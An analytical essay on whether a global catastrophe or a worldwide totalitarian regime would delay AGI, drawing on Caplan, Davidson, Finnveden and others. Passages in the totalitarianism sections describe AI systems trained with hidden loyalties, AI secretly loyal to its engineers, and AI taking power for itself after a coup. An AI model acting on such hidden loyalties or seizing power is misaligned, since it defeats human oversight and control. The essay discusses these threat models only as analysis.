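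Rodriguez's main reply is that neither the islanders nor medieval builders had anything like modern libraries. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, some 700,000 of them in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. Paper can last for centuries in a dry climate. Dartnell cautions that existing books describe how people do things now, with modern tools and supplies, and rarely explain the steps that lead up to those methods. He wants depots of instructions written for people starting again. Beckstead (2015) argues in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that staffed shelters would add little to the skills and supplies that survive elsewhere. If he is right, depots would help more than shelters.

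In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill finds reasons in history for optimism about recovery. The Black Death killed at least a quarter of Europe's people without ending its civilisation, and Hiroshima regained roughly its former population within about a decade of the atomic bomb. The Roman Empire held about 30% of the world's people at its height, according to Kurzgesagt's *Sources* (references for an educational video on collapse), but its fall did not end farming, writing or metalworking.

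These cases show that people persist in rebuilding, but each disaster left much of the world intact. Hiroshima received food and materials from the rest of Japan, and scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad kept ancient texts that western Europe had lost. After a worldwide collapse there might be no such outside help, so the speed of these recoveries is a poor guide to how quickly civilisation would recover, unless the disaster spared whole regions.

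### Further catastrophes

A long recovery would give other disasters time to strike, though natural disasters are the lesser worry. Rodriguez estimates the chance of natural extinction at 1 in 870,000 per year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. At that rate, people would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering before a natural disaster wipes them out.

Wars would be a greater danger, particularly once survivors had rebuilt modern weapons. If an industrial society needed 200 years to get from its first factories to advanced AI, and had a 0.1% chance of another collapse each year, each attempt would have a 0.999^200, or 82%, chance of success. It would need 1.2 attempts on average. Collapses at that rate would delay advanced AI but not prevent it, provided that each one left enough people, books and fuel for another attempt. For societies that fall back to a preindustrial level,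 *Population After a Catastrophe* describes recovery as slow and risky, and suggests that eventual extinction is likely. That conclusion seems too strong for most wars, since even a disaster that killed 90% of people would probably leave some industry running somewhere.

### From electricity to advanced chips

Simple electronics would return soon after electricity. In the Second World War, prisoners built radio receivers from cigarette-packet foil, razor blades and pencil graphite. Making computer chips is far harder. Solar panels require silicon almost as pure as that in microchips, and Dartnell cannot see how a society could make the panels without first having plenty of energy and advanced industry.

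Advanced chips also require a large economy. Hanson explains that people can specialise more narrowly in a larger society, so some products become possible only above a certain size. Today's world economy supports just one maker of EUV lithography machines. A recovering economy a hundredth the size of today's that devoted the same share of its output to AI could spend about $10 billion a year on chips and data centres, less than the price of one leading-edge fab. Energy would also be a constraint. Each EUV machine draws about a megawatt, the output of 175 traditional windmills fitted with generators, of the kind Rodriguez describes.

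That economy might take a long time to grow. *Population After a Catastrophe* predicts that world population would probably never regain its present level, because the preference for small families would outlast the disaster. If industry returned quickly, the population would settle far below today's. This is plausible if most survivors live in cities and have access to contraception, but less so if most are subsistence farmers who depend on their children's labour.

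A smaller economy could still make useful chips. American companies made the first microprocessors in the early 1970s, when the United States had about 200 million people and its chipmakers relied much less on foreign suppliers than chipmakers do now. A country of that size, if it were rich enough, could probably make chips like those of the 1980s or 1990s mostly by itself. Training a large AI model on them would be slow and enormously expensive. A recovery is most likely to stall for generations at this stage.

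### What AI researchers would start with

Survivors would know that machines can converse, write programs and prove theorems, and later researchers would know which approach works. Researchers in the twentieth century knew neither, and many abandoned neural networks for years. However, they also lacked the computing power they needed, which this knowledge would not provide.

Published methods would survive more easily than trained models. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is about fifteen pages long, and anyone can print it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which would fill roughly a billion printed pages. Hard drives and memory chips often fail within decades, so a model would last only if somebody kept copying it to working machines. Recent AI research is also mostly digital and could be lost in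 the same way.

Existing chips would not last through a long setback either. At the failure rate of 4% a year used above, fewer than 2% would still work after a century, so later generations would have to make their own before they could build AI again. While the old chips lasted, people might use old models running on them to learn chemistry or repair machines. That could shorten the recovery considerably, but no one has tested whether a model can guide people through building an industry.

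### How long recovery might take

The table gives rough estimates of the time until people could again build AI systems like those of 2026. These are judgements based on the evidence above. The last column gives the chance that recovery never happens.

| Deaths | Survivors | Recovery time | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion | 2 to 50 years | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 20 to 200 years | about 1% |
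| 99% | 80 million | 300 to 4,000 years | 5% to 20% |

If a catastrophe killed 10% of people, estimates of the delay to AI would depend mainly on which places were hit. A pandemic that spared chip factories and power grids might delay AI by only a few years, while a nuclear war that killed fewer people could delay it by several decades.

If half of humanity died, the time to recover would depend on whether at least one large region kept its electricity, transport and engineers. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought these systems were exceedingly unlikely to fail everywhere if the infrastructure was undamaged. The four billion survivors would also be enough for a specialised economy, since the world had about that many people in the mid-1970s. If every region lost its industry, recovery would probably take longer than 200 years.

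If 99% of people died, the time needed to return to building AI would depend mainly on population growth. If an economy needs a billion people to make advanced chips, 80 million survivors growing at 1% a year would reach that number in about 250 years, roughly the time between Britain's first factories and today's AI chips. At Hanson's rate of one doubling every thousand years, it would take about 3,600 years. Both times would be shorter if a few hundred million people were enough, and much longer if Jebari is right about industry.

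The chances of never recovering are the least certain of these figures. Carl Shulman, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, thought the risk of permanent failure was on the lower end even if a nuclear war killed the great majority of people. Toby Ord's estimate of a 0.1% chance per century of a nuclear existential catastrophe implies a similarly low risk. The yearly chance of 0.05% to 0.2% estimated above for a war that causes a setback amounts to about 5% to 18% per century, so on Ord's estimate between about 1 in 180 and 1 in 50 of these setbacks would be permanent. The figure for a catastrophe that kills 99% of people is higher because Rodriguez's arguments for recovery rely heavily on institutions and practical skills, which may not survive so many deaths.

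## How a worldwide totalitarian regime could arise and last

A worldwide totalitarian regime could hold up AI development only while it stayed in power and enforced a ban on it. No government has ever ruled the world, and most twentieth-century totalitarian states lasted decades or less. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that they ended for reasons that would not apply to a world government. Later writers add that AI could help such a government stay in power far longer than any earlier regime.

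### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

A totalitarian government seeks control over all of social life, including what people believe, whereas an authoritarian one demands political obedience and mostly leaves private life alone. Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) lists typical features of totalitarianism, taken from the historian Richard Pipes: an ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. Caplan traces them all to the aim of turning ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. Most people resist this change, so the rulers need terror to bring it about.

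Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet government killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million. China also shows how totalitarianism differs from other dictatorships. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives and gave farmers back practical control of their land. The Communist Party kept its monopoly on power, so China was still a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer counts it as totalitarian.

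### Why past regimes ended

In a preview of the chapter, published on the economics website Econlib in 2005, Caplan argued that these regimes were short-lived largely by accident rather than by nature. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years because it lost a war that its generals had been less eager than Hitler to start. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan sees every reason to think he would have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy.

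Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers and publicly condemned Stalin. The leaders who removed him stopped the public criticism of Stalin, but as they aged, they struggled to find reliable veterans of the Stalin years to succeed them. In 1985 they chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose limited reforms got out of control. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

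Caplan argues that communist governments could have sustained their policies, but changed course because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for them. Many people instead attribute the change to economic failure, but Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions of their subjects starved, and that reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He concludes that succession is the weak point of totalitarian rule. The Politburo could have kept reformers out of power by considering only hardliners in 1985, and Mao could have done so by having Deng killed.

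Caplan thinks leaders lost faith mainly because free countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials, who included the future leaders, travelled more than anyone else and could see that people abroad were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting off contact, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can no longer borrow new ideas. Its economy and army fall behind until other countries can overthrow it at little risk.

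Officials in a totalitarian world government would have no freer country to compare it with, and no rival could overtake it if its economy stagnated. Caplan adds that stagnation might even help the regime last, since officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against dangerous change. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, could also be stable, but each state would have to keep up with the others, and any region that broke away might become free.

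The evidence for this argument is thin. Caplan himself says that the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc is only one observation. Some of the changes after Stalin's death also had causes inside the country. Within a month of his death, the new leadership declared an amnesty that would free more than a million prisoners, too soon for foreign comparisons to have had much new effect. Stalin had ordered the deaths of many senior communists, so those who outlived him had a personal reason to end the terror. The heirs of a world dictator would have the same reason, even if there were no free countries left for them to envy.

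### Routes to world rule

Conquest is the most obvious route, but no one has come close to conquering the world. The British Empire, the largest in history, covered about a quarter of the world's land. Toby Ord, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, considers it unclear whether Hitler or Stalin wanted to control the whole world or could have made their regimes last. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, so a conqueror would have to disarm several of them before they could retaliate.

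A large technological lead might make a worldwide totalitarian regime possible. Nick Bostrom suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could let one country, or a group of countries, subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would let others copy the breakthrough before they could be subjugated. The one clear precedent supports him, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not conquer the Soviet Union. But a lead of months in AI could become decisive if AI systems improved themselves fast enough.

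Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically. He wrote that European countries had moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest, and that other continents might copy them and later merge. A shared danger could speed this up. For example, an environmental agency with the power to enforce its decisions everywhere would end up running much of each country's economy. He saw at least a modest chance that a world government would then become totalitarian, with no free countries left outside it.

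Attempts to prevent one catastrophe could therefore cause another. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of disaster might be used to justify world government. For example, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, says that if small groups could engineer pandemics, governments might unite to watch everybody. It still thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not move away from it. Bostrom, however, suggested in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do.

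Countries have not moved towards world government since Caplan wrote. Britain left the European Union in 2020, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 192 in 2008 and 193 now. But Caplan was considering a period of centuries, so eighteen years of evidence should change his estimate only slightly.

A catastrophe could also lead to dictatorship through emergency powers, which governments take in a crisis and sometimes keep. The German government suspended civil liberties the day after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, and the Nazis never restored them. After a nuclear war or a severe famine, many people might accept rationing, forced labour and censorship in exchange for food and safety. But national dictatorships are a much more likely result than a worldwide one, because emergency powers extend only to a country's own borders. To rule the world, a government would also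 have to come through the disaster far stronger than all the others, and after a disaster that severe it might lack the fuel, vehicles and computers to control distant countries.

AI could let a very small group seize power. Coups have always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that this protection disappears once AI can do those people's work. They describe three dangers. A head of state or a company's chief executive could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopts. One group could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

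A coup in one country would still not produce a world regime unless that country outgrew or defeated the rest. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson discussed whether AI could make this possible. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI systems with the seizure of power and cannot easily use people to keep those systems in check. The systems might therefore take power for themselves, and the world would then be ruled by AI rather than by a human.

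This route also requires very capable AI to exist first. A regime that needed AGI to gain power could not delay AGI, though it could still prevent the steps from AGI to superintelligence.

### How long dictatorships last and how they fall

Data on ordinary dictatorships are a better test of Caplan's claims than a handful of totalitarian states. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, Barbara Geddes (1999) found that military governments lasted roughly 9 years on average, governments built around one person 15 years and single-party governments 23 years. An average of 23 years corresponds to a little over a 4% chance of falling each year. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a constant yearly rate of about 0.07%, some sixty times lower. Real rates decline over time because the weakest regimes fall early, but the gap is still very large.

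Most dictators who lose power lose it to their own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
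| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

A world government would have no foreign enemies, but foreigners removed only one in twenty of these leaders. Caplan argues that free countries also threaten a regime indirectly, because their example weakens the rulers' faith, and these figures cannot measure that effect. The figures do suggest that a world dictator would still face the main danger, removal by generals and ministers. A coup often replaces one dictator with another, so regimes last longer than leaders do.

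A leader's death is less dangerous to a regime than Caplan's account might suggest. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. In two of these cases, Stalin's and Mao's, the party kept power but policy changed enormously. A new leader who saw no need for a ban on AI could likewise end it without a change of regime.

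Even a small risk at each succession adds up over a thousand years. If each leader rules for 25 years, the regime has 40 leaders and 39 successions. With a 92% chance of surviving each succession, its chance of surviving them all is 0.92^39, or about 4%. With a 99% chance, it would be about 68%. To last that long, a regime would have to handle succession much more reliably than dictatorships have so far, or avoid it.

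North Korea has come closest to lasting totalitarianism. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union existed, and has twice passed power from father to son without relaxing its control much. Its survival counts against Caplan's expectation that stronger neighbours will eventually overwhelm an isolated regime. North Korea has fallen far behind South Korea economically, but its nuclear weapons make an attack very dangerous and China supplies much of what it needs.

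Older isolated states lasted longer, though none was totalitarian in Caplan's sense. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868 and kept most foreigners out for over two hundred of those years. Their rule collapsed within fifteen years of the arrival of American warships in 1853, which broadly fits Caplan's argument. A reader of his 2005 preview suggested that ancient Egypt lasted thousands of years because it lacked outside pressure. But Egypt had about thirty dynasties, and its central government broke down several times, so the kingship lasted much longer than any set of rulers.

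### How AI could make a regime last

Caplan thought better surveillance would add little, because the Soviet Union kept its people in fear after Stalin by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worried more about technology that would solve the problem of succession. A leader who never aged would hardly need a successor. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify sceptics before they could rise in the party, and drugs might make people docile.

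80,000 Hours takes surveillance more seriously and mentions improved lie detection, which could keep anyone but true believers out of government. It quotes Ord, who points out that AI could monitor in detail everything that happens in public places, both physical and online. The East German secret police needed about 90,000 employees to watch 16 million people, and could read only a fraction of what they collected. AI systems can already read messages and search video in quantities that no human staff could handle. Such monitoring would help a regime detect the conspiracies that bring down most dictators, since plotters have to communicate.

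AI could also make enforcement more reliable. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let a crowd of about 70,000 demonstrators march, and in August 1991 Soviet troops did not storm the Russian parliament. Both governments fell soon afterwards. Automated police and weapons that did what their controllers wanted would not hold back out of sympathy with a crowd. If machines also did most of the work, the regime would no longer have to fear strikes or feed its workers well enough to keep them productive.

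The hardest problem is keeping the regime's goals the same for centuries. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals and run institutions that pursue them for at least millions of years. People age, die and raise children who disagree with them, but an AI system is a file that engineers can copy exactly. A regime could keep copies of a trusted system in many places, compare them regularly and restore any that changed from the others. If the founders' wishes were unclear in a new situation, officials could start up an original copy and ask what it would have decided.

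Suppose a regime keeps five copies, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and repairs them annually by majority vote. The system fails only if at least three become corrupted in the same year. If the copies fail independently, the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 per year, or 1% over a thousand years. With nine copies, the chance over a thousand years falls to about 1 in 80,000. But independence is doubtful, because a hacker who found a flaw in one copy could exploit it in all of them, and a mistake in the original goals would be in every copy from the start.

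*AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be possible, and does not claim that anyone is likely to do it. It also assumes that people will be able to build AGI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed the idea that AI could keep societies stable for billions of years among the weakest parts of his case, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". That discussion drew on informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* has since set out the reasoning in far more detail, but the technology it discusses does not exist.

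The most powerful of these methods require AGI. A regime that came to power before AGI and refused to build it would have good surveillance but would still depend on human soldiers, officials and heirs, so past dictatorships are a much better guide to how long it would last than they are for a regime with AGI.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

Rulers who punish people for bringing bad news stop hearing it. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and during China's Great Leap Forward local officials reported huge harvests while about 30 million people starved. A world government would have far more places to misunderstand. Caplan accepts that totalitarian governments are worse at foreseeing disasters, but he thinks they can respond well to the disasters they take seriously, as Stalin did when he made nuclear weapons his first priority. Mistakes would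 also be less dangerous to a world government because it would have no rivals to exploit them. AI could give rulers more honest reports than frightened officials do, but only about the things the rulers chose to measure.

The ruling group could also split. A world government would need commanders and governors on every continent, each with their own forces and supplies, and a disputed succession could turn them into rivals. Orwell thought totalitarian states at war help to keep one another in power, because having an enemy maintains the party's fervour. Caplan cites this as a reason several such states could last, but it also suggests that a single world state would be less united. If a large region then broke away, there would again be an example of a free society, which Caplan considers highly corrosive to totalitarian rule.

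Beliefs change even among people who profit from a system. The founders of a totalitarian movement are usually sincere, as Caplan says, but many later members join for the benefits, and the leadership comes to care more about staying in power than about remaking human nature. Such rulers may drop any policy that becomes inconvenient. Fixed AI goals would prevent this only if each new generation of leaders left them unchanged, or if the AI could overrule the leaders. The second option would require the founders to hand power to a machine, which many dictators would be unwilling to do.

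Technology also helps a regime's opponents. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise, and Ord mentions encrypted messages as a tool of rebellion today. But dictatorships have become better at controlling the internet since the 2000s, and encrypting messages does not hide where people are or whom they meet. Technology probably favours governments more now than when Caplan wrote.

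### Estimates of the probability

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He also gave four conditional estimates.

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same technology comes under extensive government regulation | 10% |
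| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two estimates differ by a factor of 250, so the overall figure depends mainly on how likely world government is. Caplan doesn't estimate that probability, but his numbers imply an upper limit. If *p* is the chance that the number of countries falls to one, and every other outcome carries a risk of at least 0.1%, then 25% × *p* + 0.1% × (1 − *p*) cannot exceed 5%, so *p* is at most about 20%. Anyone who thinks world government is much less likely than that should also think 5% is too high, unless they expect several totalitarian states to share the world.

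Caplan called the 5% figure a guess that involved a good deal of complexity. He wrote on Econlib in August 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. The estimate also excludes some regimes that would set AI back, such as one that lasted three hundred years.

In an April 2024 version of its page, 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower than Caplan does, but gives no figure of its own. It describes his 5% as the chance of "perpetual totalitarianism", which is a stronger claim than a thousand years, so the two may disagree less than it seems. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 50 chance per century of existential catastrophe from a group of "other" human-caused risks. Lasting dystopia seems to belong in that group, so its share would be less than 1 in 50. Ord counts only regimes that permanently ruin humanity's long-term prospects. He would call a regime that fell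 after a thousand years and left people free to recover "a dark age in our story".

Forecasting tournaments have been little help so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament defined catastrophes by the number of deaths, so a regime that kept its subjects alive would not have counted. Forecasters could give useful estimates of some early steps, such as a coup in a country with advanced AI or a treaty that created a world police force. But they would have no track record and no past case to start from in estimating the chance that a world regime would last a thousand years. Caplan's 5% is one economist's judgement, made before modern AI existed, and an equally careful person could defend a figure ten times smaller.

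## Whether such a regime would stop AI or build it

A totalitarian world government could ban AI research but would also have strong reasons to pursue it. AI can help rulers watch a population and enforce their orders, though a sufficiently capable system might replace the rulers. The regime would delay an intelligence explosion only if it took power before one happened and then held the research back.

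### Why rulers might stop AI

Economists have traditionally expected dictatorship to hold back invention. The usual reasons, summarised in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), are that technological change erodes rulers' power and income, and that people have less reason to invent things the state may seize. New industries also create rich people who owe the ruler nothing. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for about three months after he criticised financial regulators in October 2020.

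A superintelligence would be far more dangerous to a dictator than a rich businessman would be. Dictators mostly lose power to their own generals and ministers, and they try to prevent this by dismissing these officials, jailing them or setting them against one another. These methods might all fail against an AI system that ran the army and wrote the reports the dictator relied on. Even a less capable system could be secretly loyal to the engineers who trained it. A cautious dictator might therefore decide to have no such systems at all.

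Governments today can hardly act on that fear, because a rival might build the technology first. A world government would have no rivals, so it could ban AI without that risk. If Caplan is right that such a regime could stagnate safely, it would give up only the wealth and medicine that AI might have brought, and most of the people who lost out would have no say in the ban.

But the rulers might want AI's medical benefits for themselves. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. An ageing dictator who believed AI could cure ageing might accept risks that a younger one would refuse.

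### Past restrictions on technology

In 1371 the first Ming emperor of China banned private trade by sea, largely to control the coast. The government still sent Admiral Zheng He on seven voyages between 1405 and 1433, some as far as East Africa. It then ended the voyages, partly because of their cost and the need to defend the northern border. By 1500, according to Louise Levathes's *When China Ruled the Seas* (1994), building a ship with more than two masts was punishable by death.

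Smugglers defied the trade ban, and coastal raids became so serious in the 1550s that in 1567 the government licensed private merchants to sail from a port in Fujian. Foreign buyers had kept the smugglers in business, but no foreign navy had forced the government to change its policy. Foreign competition had more effect on the navy, since China began building modern warships only in the 1860s, after losing two wars to Britain.

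Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. From 1607 the Tokugawa shoguns restricted gunmaking to licensed smiths. The historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals, contrary to the account in Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) of a country choosing to return to the sword. But Japan had largely stopped improving guns, and its soldiers still carried matchlocks in the 1840s. Foreign competition did end this stagnation. News of Britain's attack on China prompted the shogunate to watch a demonstration of Western gunnery in 1841, and after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's regional lords bought many modern rifles.

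The Soviet Union banned genetics in August 1948 in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes exist. Thousands of biologists lost their jobs. Foreign competition weakened the ban without ending it. Nuclear physicists, who knew how far Western biology had advanced, gave geneticists refuge in their institutes in the late 1950s. But Khrushchev kept protecting Lysenko, and official policy changed only after he lost power in October 1964.

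Soviet newspapers also attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A 1954 philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience. But Soviet engineers had been building computers since the late 1940s, and the armed forces needed them for work on missiles and nuclear weapons. In *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), Slava Gerovitch describes how military researchers helped rehabilitate the subject in 1955. By 1961 the Communist Party's programme was promoting it. The campaign failed so quickly mainly because the Soviet Union was competing with the United States.

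The restrictions in China and Japan lasted about two centuries or more, while those in the Soviet Union lasted less than twenty years. This is some evidence that rulers without strong rivals can hold technology back for longer. Four cases are too few to prove it, and Japan was also at peace for most of the period, so its rulers had little need for better guns. People in China and Japan kept using the restricted technology. But a ban on advanced AI would only have to prevent improvement, and Japanese guns did largely stop improving.

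The Soviet treatment of computers may be the closest precedent for how such a regime would treat AI. The government publicly condemned the theory behind computers while its armed forces used them.

### Why rulers might build AI

An elected leader who loses power can usually return to private life, but a dictator may be jailed or killed. Surveillance and obedient enforcers are therefore worth more to a dictator than to almost anyone else. A dictator who feared disloyal soldiers might consider automated ones worth the risk.

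Beraja and colleagues tested whether Chinese prefectures (administrative areas below provinces) bought more facial-recognition AI for their police after a quarter with more unrest. They used reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and software registrations from 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI.

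When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other change, such as a growing local economy, might have caused both increases. The researchers therefore used only the variation in unrest that they could predict from local weather and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. This gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

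To test whether the purchases suppressed unrest, the study compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually encourages it. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced the effect by at least half, but cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools had no clear effect either. The evidence that AI suppressed unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases, because the one-quarter reduction is statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of the four versions of the analysis.

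The contracts also helped the firms. After winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products over two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

Unrest at home drove these purchases, so a world government would have a similar motive to buy AI, even without foreign rivals. This weakens the argument that it could do without new technology. Beraja and colleagues also mention Soviet aerospace and the chemical industry of imperial Germany, where undemocratic governments paid for innovation that made them more powerful. Both countries had strong rivals, so these cases are less relevant to a world government.

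But the study counts mostly modest new products, and it does not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability. Facial recognition can't take over a government, so a regime could buy such tools for its police while banning research on more general systems, or allow that research only in its own laboratories. Those laboratories might still progress slowly, because without competitors they would have no reason to hurry, and the rulers could test each system for years before allowing a better one. Even a regime that wanted AI could therefore delay an intelligence explosion.

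### Which comes first, the regime or AGI

The technologies that could best keep a totalitarian regime in power would also make an intelligence explosion possible. If a regime needs AGI to last, it can't become lasting until AI is at or near superintelligence. Whether the regime is an obstacle to an intelligence explosion depends on when it arises.

A world regime that banned AGI before anyone built it would be an obstacle to both AGI and superintelligence. It would have to unite or conquer the world before someone built AGI, and it would then depend on human soldiers and officials. If it were as fragile as the average single-party government, which has a little over a 4% chance of falling each year, it would have only about a 1% chance of lasting a century. At a tenth of that rate, it would have about a 65% chance of lasting a century, but still only about a 1% chance of lasting a thousand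 years. Such a regime is therefore much more likely to delay AGI than to stop it permanently.

AI systems like those of 2026 might help such a regime last longer than past dictatorships. The rulers could keep those systems for surveillance and ban anything more capable. But they would depend on engineers who understood the technology, and some could resume the banned work after a coup or a change of leader.

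**A regime could use AGI to take power, then stop further progress.** This could prevent superintelligence (Chalmers's "AI++"), though it would not delay AGI. The regime could use its AI systems to find anyone working on better ones, and if Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, the ban could last for millions of years.

Rulers would find it difficult to stop AI development at exactly the right point. They would need a large lead to overpower countries with nuclear weapons, and the obvious way to get one would be to have their AGI design a more capable AI. They would therefore be most tempted to start an intelligence explosion before they were secure enough to ban one. Millions of copies of an AGI working together might also amount to a superintelligence, even if no single copy was more intelligent than a person.

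A regime that rules through superintelligence would not be an obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because the explosion would already have happened. Such a regime might be one of the worst possible results, but it should not change estimates of when superintelligence will arrive.

Caplan's 5% estimate does not distinguish regimes that would stop AI from regimes that would build it, so it is not the probability that totalitarianism stops AI. Only regimes that arise before AGI matter for forecasting AGI, and some of those would build it. The evidence on what rulers do with technology is too mixed to justify more than a guess. A reasonable guess is that about half of these regimes would hold AI back for decades or longer if they survived that long.

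### What it would take to halt AI worldwide

Governments might also halt AI without a totalitarian regime. Whether they could depends on how many people can build dangerous systems, because a few large companies are much easier to monitor than everyone with a computer.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary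 so widely that a few people want mass destruction. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

He illustrates it by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could remove these materials, and deterrence would fail against people willing to die. To prevent disaster, states would have to watch everybody. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

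Stopping AI does not yet require such a regime. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category, in which a few powerful actors have incentives to do something dangerous. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to change those incentives. States would instead need a way to make binding agreements with one another and check that everyone complied.

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published a detailed proposal of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. That is about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Inspectors would monitor training runs of between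 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and keep it where inspectors could check its use.

The limit on unmonitored chips is low enough to work at first. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would take about five years to perform 10²⁴. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, so inspectors would have far fewer places to check than if they had to monitor every home computer.

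Nuclear inspections are a partial precedent for enforcing a halt on AI without a dictatorship. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and most of the countries that accept international nuclear inspections are not dictatorships. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points to control of plutonium as one reason nuclear weapons remain hard to make, although much of the necessary knowledge is public. Controlling advanced chips could similarly help enforce a halt on AI, but research would be harder to inspect. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a large secret programme to develop them.

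The longer a halt lasted, the more intrusive it would have to be, because better algorithms reduce the computation a model needs. If efficiency kept doubling every 8 months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only about 6 × 10²³ five years later, less than the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Such a ban would slow algorithmic progress, but enforcing it would mean supervising what researchers study and publish.

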